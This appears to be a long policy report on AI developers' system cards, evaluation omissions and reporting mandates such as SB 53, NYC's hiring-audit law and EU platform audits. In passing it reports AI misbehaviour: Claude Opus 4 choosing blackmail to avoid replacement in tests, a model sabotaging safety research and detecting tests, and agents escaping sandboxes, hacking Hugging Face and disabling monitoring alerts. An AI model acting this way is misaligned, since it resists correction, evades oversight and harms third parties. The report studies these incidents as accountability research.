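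Competition seems to change this. Of these models, 789 were on a public leaderboard that ranked language models by their average score on six tests. Among them, a score one standard deviation higher went with 53% lower odds of documenting risks, equivalent to a drop from the group's average chance of 8.7% to about 4%. Developers who compete on scores may see little to gain from writing about faults. However, only about 69 of the 789 models documented any risks, so the estimate rests on few cases. Individuals also contributed most of the models on the site, and their habits are weak evidence of how a company like OpenAI behaves.

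Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found safety-specific content in 75% of the cards for the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. But they searched for keywords, and often found only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no test behind it. The amount written depended on the developer and had almost no relation to the number of downloads, so users don't appear to choose models for their fuller cards.

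### From a missing test to a missing card

Meta's card for Llama 4 describes no test of whether the model can automate AI research or scheme against its overseers. Meta may have run such tests and left them out, but it may well have run none. An employee of one AI company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

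Developers sometimes report that they ran a test but not how the model did. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, collected several cases in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks and reported only that the model generally did better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into two of the three networks, Stein-Perlman inferred that the missing score must be high.

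A score can also mean little without a comparison. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six sets of chemistry and biology questions and compared them with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with people's. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three sets and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one set, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, which makes the model look somewhat better than it was.

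The same report omits the total number of tests from which Google took its results. Google mentioned that experts had also probed the model with open-ended questions, but Stein-Perlman found results only for the six multiple-choice sets. Readers don't know how many open-ended sessions there were or how many went badly.

A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the results is harder to catch. Anthropic comes closest to an example. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one set of biology questions saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the test to rule out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, Anthropic did not repeat this and said only that its models were below the threshold. Anthropic had also once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, but later allowed only one try. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would pass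 65% of the time under the old rule and 10% of the time under the new one. Neither change proves that Anthropic chose the rule to suit the results.

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score without leaving a visible gap in the system card. Meta's cyber tests made one of its models look harmless. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the model's success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had earlier measured it at 0.51. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why.

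The format of a test can hide progress between models. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so the choice of format looks like an accident of timing.

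An evaluator may also test a version of the model that the public never gets, as Apollo Research did with an early version of Claude Opus 4. Further training can make a behaviour rarer or more common, so the evaluator's results don't show how the released model behaves unless someone repeats the test on it.

The largest omission occurs when a company releases a model without any card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that the model still had no card on 9 April. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including safety evaluations, with every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson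 said that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

Google had published some results by 9 June, when Stein-Perlman criticized them. Reed and colleagues date the version they studied to 27 June, three months after the launch. People were using the model in the meantime. OpenAI also published its card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, late, weeks after it first released the tool.

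### Do the results support the conclusions?

Stein-Perlman's main objection is that the companies report results that often look strong, conclude that the model is not too dangerous, and don't explain how the results support that conclusion. The objection would stand even if they had published every score.

To show that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer needs a test that a model capable of helping would pass. It also needs a reason to think a score below some level means the model would help only slightly, and evidence that it made a serious effort to get the model's best score. Stein-Perlman found that the companies mostly reported the score and left out the rest.

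OpenAI's account of o3 is his clearest case. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it did not say what result would have changed its mind. For cyberattacks, it argued that its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles. But Deep Research had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said what score would count as dangerous.

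Stein-Perlman had a similar complaint about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic decided did not need the strong safeguards it gave Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its decision. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google's scores on cyberattack tests were low enough to suggest safety, though Google had not stated its thresholds.

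One reader of the post asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is, and called the argument circular. Another defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests are short while real projects require a model to remember and learn over weeks, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little practical use. On this view, weak elicitation matters less, because even a better score would be weak evidence that the model is useful in practice. But the same reader could not see why Anthropic had then treated only one of its two models as possibly dangerous.

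The argument about short tests is a reasonable defence of the companies' conclusions, but not of how they reported them. If OpenAI thought that o3 could outscore experts and still not help a novice, it could have said so and given its evidence, so that outsiders could judge its reasoning. Stein-Perlman mainly asked for this explanation, and thought it would be easy to provide.

His evidence on elicitation is weaker. He calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that bad elicitation happens and can completely change a result, but not how common it is.

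Another reader complained that Anthropic's card had only a few lines on tests in which Claude blackmailed developers who planned to replace it, despite the publicity the tests received. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had given 30 pages to the model's behaviour, and that his own criticism was about tests of ability, because the companies based their safety claims on those. Anthropic later published a separate study of the blackmail.

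### Failures that developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 partly answers Stein-Perlman, because it explains the company's reasoning and lets readers see how little evidence Anthropic had. The company admitted that it was in a "gray zone" where its tests could no longer clearly rule out dangerous autonomy, and it expected this to get worse with later models. According to Yaniv Golan's critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic then based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and on general impressions. Apollo Research could not get meaningful results because the model too often recognized that it was in a test, and Golan objects that Anthropic treated this serious problem as a footnote.

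In June 2026 Anthropic published a joint card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It included a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test it. Anthropic also reported that the model had become worse at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. It said changes to the instructions the model receives in the claude.ai app had largely fixed this and some weaknesses in child safety. Companies that build their own products on the model would not necessarily benefit from those changes.

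Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared this card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* acknowledges that Anthropic disclosed the declines in safety but criticizes it for placing them quietly under a reassuring headline. The criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic's summary opens the topic by stating that the models generally perform like earlier ones. But the decline on suicide and self-harm appears in the same summary, where even a hurried reader is likely to see it.

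Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because they depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic had stopped giving some details about test questions that leaked into the model's training data, but it still disclosed more about such leaks than OpenAI and Google did.

The most disputed item was a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed it in the card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, puts its frequency at 0.03% of queries and argues that Anthropic damaged trust by burying the disclosure deep in the document. In a card this long, a developer can disclose an unwelcome fact and still expect few customers to notice it.

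OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 also reports declines in safety. Simula calls them comparable to Anthropic's and considers this a pattern across the leading developers, although its published summary gives no figures for OpenAI. Both companies therefore report at least some bad results, including ones that outsiders found. Critics now argue more about emphasis and whether anyone can check the figures than about omission.

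In its September 2026 card for two updated models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their instructions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. A developer that only wanted to reassure readers would be unlikely to volunteer this. However, some of the incidents were already public, and leaving the estimate unchanged would have been hard to defend.

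### Gaps that nobody planned

Developers may honestly leave things out because they ran out of time, though they choose the release dates themselves. Reed and colleagues note that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time constraints. A team with a few days may run each test once, use the tools it has and skip the comparison with human experts, all of which would show up as omissions in the studies above. Google says its staff finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release and only the report was late. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies feel more pressure than before to be first.

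People at AI companies and nonprofit developers told Reuel and colleagues that they had no meaningful evaluations for many social harms and too few researchers to design them. In a Hugging Face survey cited by Chakraborti and colleagues, respondents called risk sections the longest and hardest part of a model card to write. In biology, publishing a test question could help an attacker or spoil the test for later models.

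Developers can also be wrong about their own models. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how Google's announcement of PaLM, an earlier language model, would have led readers to overrate it. PaLM often did worse when users asked it to reason step by step, a method that helps most models. The article warns against assuming deceit, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

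Legal and communications staff could add to the gaps when they review a draft. A lawyer might cut an uncertain finding to avoid a misleading statement, and a press officer might move a failure from the summary to page 90, even if the researchers didn't intend to hide anything. This is plausible in any large company, but none of the studies above measured it, because they compared published documents and only someone with the drafts could see what reviewers removed.

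The interviews by Reuel and colleagues contain some direct evidence that omissions are intentional. One company employee said of bias that "given the current political climate" it was "something we downplay". Another said that companies report nothing on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". These are anonymous remarks from a small group, and the researchers did not treat them as representative. But the same study found that reporting on both bias and environmental impact had fallen.

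### A forecast of worse cards

Some AI safety researchers expect system cards to get worse, though the mixed trends so far don't confirm this. Their main reason is that a frank report will hurt a developer more as models become more dangerous. A government that reads of a high risk may stop a release or slow the company down, and near the end of a close race, a delay of a few months could decide who wins. The developer would then have reason to mislead its own government and staff as well as the public.

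They also expect practical problems. If models improve faster, staff will have less time to test each one and may more often test an earlier version. Staff may also let AI systems write parts of the card before those systems can do it well. Companies will guard their methods more closely, so more of the safety argument will depend on information outsiders can't see.

Other changes could improve the cards. AI systems can repeat experiments and read far more test transcripts than a human team could. Governments, rivals and outside researchers will also have more reason to study the cards closely as the stakes rise, and a developer that expects this may take more care. The forecasters think these improvements are real but will probably not be enough.

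## Does a legal duty to report produce more candid reports?

A law can require a developer to publish a system card, but it may not get the developer to describe its failures. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so the better evidence comes from two older mandates. New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have published yearly audits since late 2024. Both laws produced documents that would probably not exist otherwise. Companies were more candid where the law specified what they had to measure than where they could define their own duties.

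### New York City's hiring law

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 because software that screens job applicants might discriminate. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates how often the software selects applicants of each race and sex, or scores them above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

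US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure.

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same tool can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city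 kept it.

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

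These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided its software is exempt, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should have complied and didn't. Readers of a system card have the same difficulty when it gives no result for a test.

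Some employers seem to have hidden their audits. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in the interview study had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. These clients probably saw publishing as the greater financial risk. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a much larger discrimination case. Lawyers may have advised some clients that breaking the city's law was safer than publishing. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the software.

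### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors had told Groves's team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. This suggests that employers withheld their bad results.

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), weakens that inference. It collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure counts audits, while the earlier study's figure counts ratios, so the two are closer than they look. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each, and the nine low ratios could have been spread over most of those reports. Many employers did publish unflattering numbers, and the auditors' accounts of withheld reports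 are better evidence of hiding than the ratios are.

The law specified the measure but left a lot of freedom in choosing the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another auditor's client had no records of applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. In the sample that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 16% of reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring. At least one auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, so they couldn't be used to assess how the software treats people.

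Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor acknowledged not knowing the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. In the example above, suppose another 20 people of unknown sex had applied. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 advanced instead, the ratio would be 1. On the worst assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

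The researchers could do this calculation only because Local Law 144 requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out. SB 53 has no comparable rule.

New York City barely enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's first two years. City staff found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the comptroller's staff called its hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Job applicants usually couldn't tell that an audit was missing, so they had little basis for a complaint. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

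This makes Local Law 144 good evidence of how companies respond to a reporting law that nobody enforces, but not of how they would respond to a strict one. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that the law, though highly imperfect, had got clients to think about responsible AI and to change how their staff talked about it. A count of published reports would miss this benefit.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

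The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public debate. Each must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year, and must publish the auditor's report. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. AI safety audits may well resemble these audits, because the duties are similarly open-ended and the company also picks the auditor.

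According to Compact (2026), auditors gave every platform except Wikipedia at least one negative conclusion in the first round, in 2024. In the second round, they gave negative opinions to 19 of the 21 platforms that had published their reports. KPMG (2026) found that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of the total between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it is one of the firms that perform the audits, and more lenient auditing would produce the same numbers.

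Auditors were much less strict about systemic risk, the most important and least defined part of the Act. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 first-round reports on these duties and finds that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had matched each risk to a remedy. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion. Platforms must also assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular feature had needed an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

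Auditors also let the platforms define the standard. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes an agreement between Meta and the accounting firm EY that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation and Meta would define ambiguous terms. In its Facebook audit, EY copied the text of each duty and added any definition Meta had supplied. The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's setting for this did not persist, but EY did not raise the problem. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are a major source of the risks in question.

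In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no opinion on most systemic-risk duties, because the European Commission was already investigating the platforms. They followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition of audit firms, which reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows an auditor to skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it. The practice leaves the public without an audit opinion on the duties that the Commission has most reason to think a platform has breached.

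X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this guidance. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it for FTI. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry coalition, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

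Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules require it periodically to protect auditors' independence. But Albert finds X's switch conspicuous, because X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion. Of the 19 platforms, only AliExpress also changed its auditor.

FTI's work also shows that an auditor can supply a standard when the law is vague. The Act requires terms and conditions to be in clear language, and FTI checked this with readability tests and stated its benchmark. X may have been less compliant than its rivals, so the number of problems FTI found doesn't prove that the other auditors missed as many.

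Illinois will require compliance audits of AI developers. If the auditors behave like EY, they will accept a developer's reading of any unclear passage in its own framework.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 is unlikely to have lengthened the best reports. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 came out before the law took effect and went far beyond its requirements. When Anthropic admits bad results in a 2026 card, it may be continuing an old habit. Changes in reporting at companies that had published little, such as xAI, are a clearer test of the law's effect. The summaries of internal-use risks are confidential, so outsiders can't judge their candour.

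The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said that this was the first model it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and with it SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

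OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, it had said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

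The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The complaint's strongest argument is about timing. OpenAI could have changed its framework first and then released the model under the new rule. Instead, it explained the rule in the release document, choosing an interpretation when that interpretation allowed the release. That doesn't show that the interpretation was wrong or that OpenAI adopted it in bad faith.

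The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state later sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

The dispute resembles the one over "substantially assists" in New York. Developers would find it harder to argue that SB 53 as a whole doesn't apply to them, since it uses thresholds of computing power and revenue. But a developer still decides whether a model triggers the duties in its framework.

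### The incentive to promise less

Because SB 53 binds a large developer to its own framework, the developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less and wording its promises vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to run a particular hacking test on every model and to withhold any model that passes more than 20% of the tasks. If it releases a model that passed 25%, a prosecutor needs only the test result to prove a violation. If another developer promises to take "appropriate measures" against cyber risk, a prosecutor would have to prove that its measures were inappropriate, and the developer could call its own experts to disagree.

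In the audit of Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act, Meta told its auditor that it takes "timely" in one article of the Act to mean within 72 hours, but Holznagel notes that it had not defined the corresponding term in another article. An auditor can check a sample of cases against a 72-hour limit, but without a defined limit can report only an impression of whether Meta acted quickly enough.

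OpenAI's framework has exposed it to criticism in the same way. AI agents attacked the websites of real businesses and governments during cybersecurity tests in 2026. After OpenAI's models were involved in one such incident in July, critics compared the models' behaviour with the framework's definition of "Critical", the level above High. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the framework requires specific safeguards before development of a Critical model can continue, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that its model had reached that level. He could ask this only because OpenAI had published a definition of the level and the safeguards it requires.

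Classifying a model cautiously can also expose a developer to complaints. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that it qualified, and the Midas Project's complaint depended on that classification. A company that had waited for definitive evidence would have avoided the complaint. If developers conclude that cautious classifications mainly help their critics, they may make fewer of them.

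The legal incentive is probably modest so far, because the maximum fine is only $1 million per violation. A lawsuit could also make embarrassing internal documents public, which may worry developers more than the fine. However, a precise framework can reassure business customers and European regulators.

Developers also had reasons to keep their promises flexible before any law bound them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, published five months before SB 53, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. Because its stated reason was competition, loose wording in a framework is weak evidence that the law caused it.

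A legislature could reduce the incentive by writing some of the promises itself, as New York City did with the impact ratio. Employers could avoid publishing the ratio and could influence the data behind it, but they could not substitute a statement that their software was fair. A fixed measure for AI models would be harder to write and would go out of date sooner.

### When the safety argument becomes paperwork

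The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, such as whether a hospital treats patients well, so they check the organization's systems for monitoring it. Managers respond by building systems that are easy to audit. Such audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", may reassure everyone even though nobody has examined the work they were worried about.

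Europe's audits of systemic risk fit this description well. EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds in YouTube's risk assessment, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them or formed its own view of the risks. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise confirm that a safety committee met, kept minutes and approved a release, without asking whether the tests the committee relied on were any good.

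The *Nimrod Review* (2009) describes a fatal example of this kind of failure. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of surveillance plane in service for more than thirty years, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use) for the fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

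The Nimrod Review concluded that most people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They used the safety case to document what they already believed, and BAE left many hazards unresolved when it handed over the work. The defence company QinetiQ, an independent adviser, failed to catch the problems.

An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake. By the time they write a risk report, they may have used the model for weeks without trouble and have a release date to meet. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer and renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

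### What a mandate can still do

Supporters of legal requirements for AI know about these failures but disagree about the remedy. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warns that companies may test their models as a performance to reassure the public, and argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organizations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only to meet a legal requirement, which can make it harder for an assessor to win support for deeper changes.

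Both views could be right, because they apply to different companies. A developer that would otherwise publish nothing discloses more by meeting the legal minimum. A large developer that released a new model without a card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking California law. A developer that already publishes more than the minimum might start publishing less, but it could have done so before the law existed.

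A mandate also makes reports easier to compare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued for transparency requirements partly because the AI industry had not agreed on its own norms, and recommended that policymakers set clear standards and back them with independent checks. Even the crude standard in Local Law 144 let Gerchick and colleagues combine 116 audits from 11 auditors, because nearly all the audits reported the same ratio for the same groups. The work still took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers recommend a public repository, a standard format that software can read, and a duty to keep old audits available.

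Enforcement needs a written duty too. The comptroller could find 17 potential violations where the city had found one because the law specified what an audit must contain. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored an accusation from the Midas Project that its release broke a promise. Under SB 53, the company had to defend its reading of the framework as a matter of law. In doing so, it publicly disclosed that it had judged the model's autonomy using proxy tests and its own experts' opinions.

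## What happens to a developer that reports its own failures?

For an AI developer, the disclosure costs in Verrecchia's model include hostile press coverage, lawsuits and investigations. A developer preparing to go public must also disclose serious legal trouble to investors. Recent cases give some idea of how large these costs are, and the law can reduce some of them.

### The blackmail headlines

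In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The model tried blackmail in 84% of runs, even when, according to the emails, the new system shared its values. Anthropic added that the model tended to use milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when it had more options.

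TechCrunch's headline that day was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained that the company was fictional, but someone who saw only the headlines could have thought that Claude had threatened a real person.

The headlines also made the behaviour look unique to Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. Because Anthropic had looked for this weakness and reported it, it got the bad publicity for a problem that its rivals' models shared.

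The coverage did no obvious financial damage to Anthropic. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, about three times its value in March. Rapid sales growth could have masked some harm, so the higher valuation doesn't prove there was none. But a rival deciding whether to publish a similar result would have found little sign that the coverage had put off Anthropic's investors.

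### Lawsuits and investigations

Legal trouble could cost a developer much more than bad press. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), at least eight states had sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026 over harm that its chatbot had allegedly done to children and adults. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that OpenAI would have to disclose Florida's lawsuit in its filing for a share offering, at a time when analysts expected a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

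A company's own records can also be used against it. In its case, Florida relies on OpenAI's documents to prove that the chief executive, Sam Altman, knew about the danger, as University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) explains. The state says that the documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled his safety staff. If a court accepts this, employees who write down a risk will be creating evidence for a future plaintiff, even if the company never publishes it.

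OpenAI faced other cases after its agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit also cites a new state law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that fifteen other states have demanded that the company preserve its records of the attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry.

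### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has yet tested his allegations.

The first allegation relevant to reporting is that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments that a model should not be able to leave. Bonta alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing after it had evidence that the sandboxes were too weak. In the weeks before the attack, he says, OpenAI ignored or missed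 signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that it could have foreseen this one. The Associated Press reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state also cites research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that more capable models were harder to supervise.

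Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld information. The company told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to International Business Times UK's article on the complaint, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were cyberattacks, although Bonta's press statement calls them "cyber incidents". He says that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

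OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow that the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes the second claim, citing an agent's June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics site. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) lends this some support, reporting that the evaluator METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California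 Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The state wants a court to order safer testing, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. California courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million. In 2022, penalties counted this way left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

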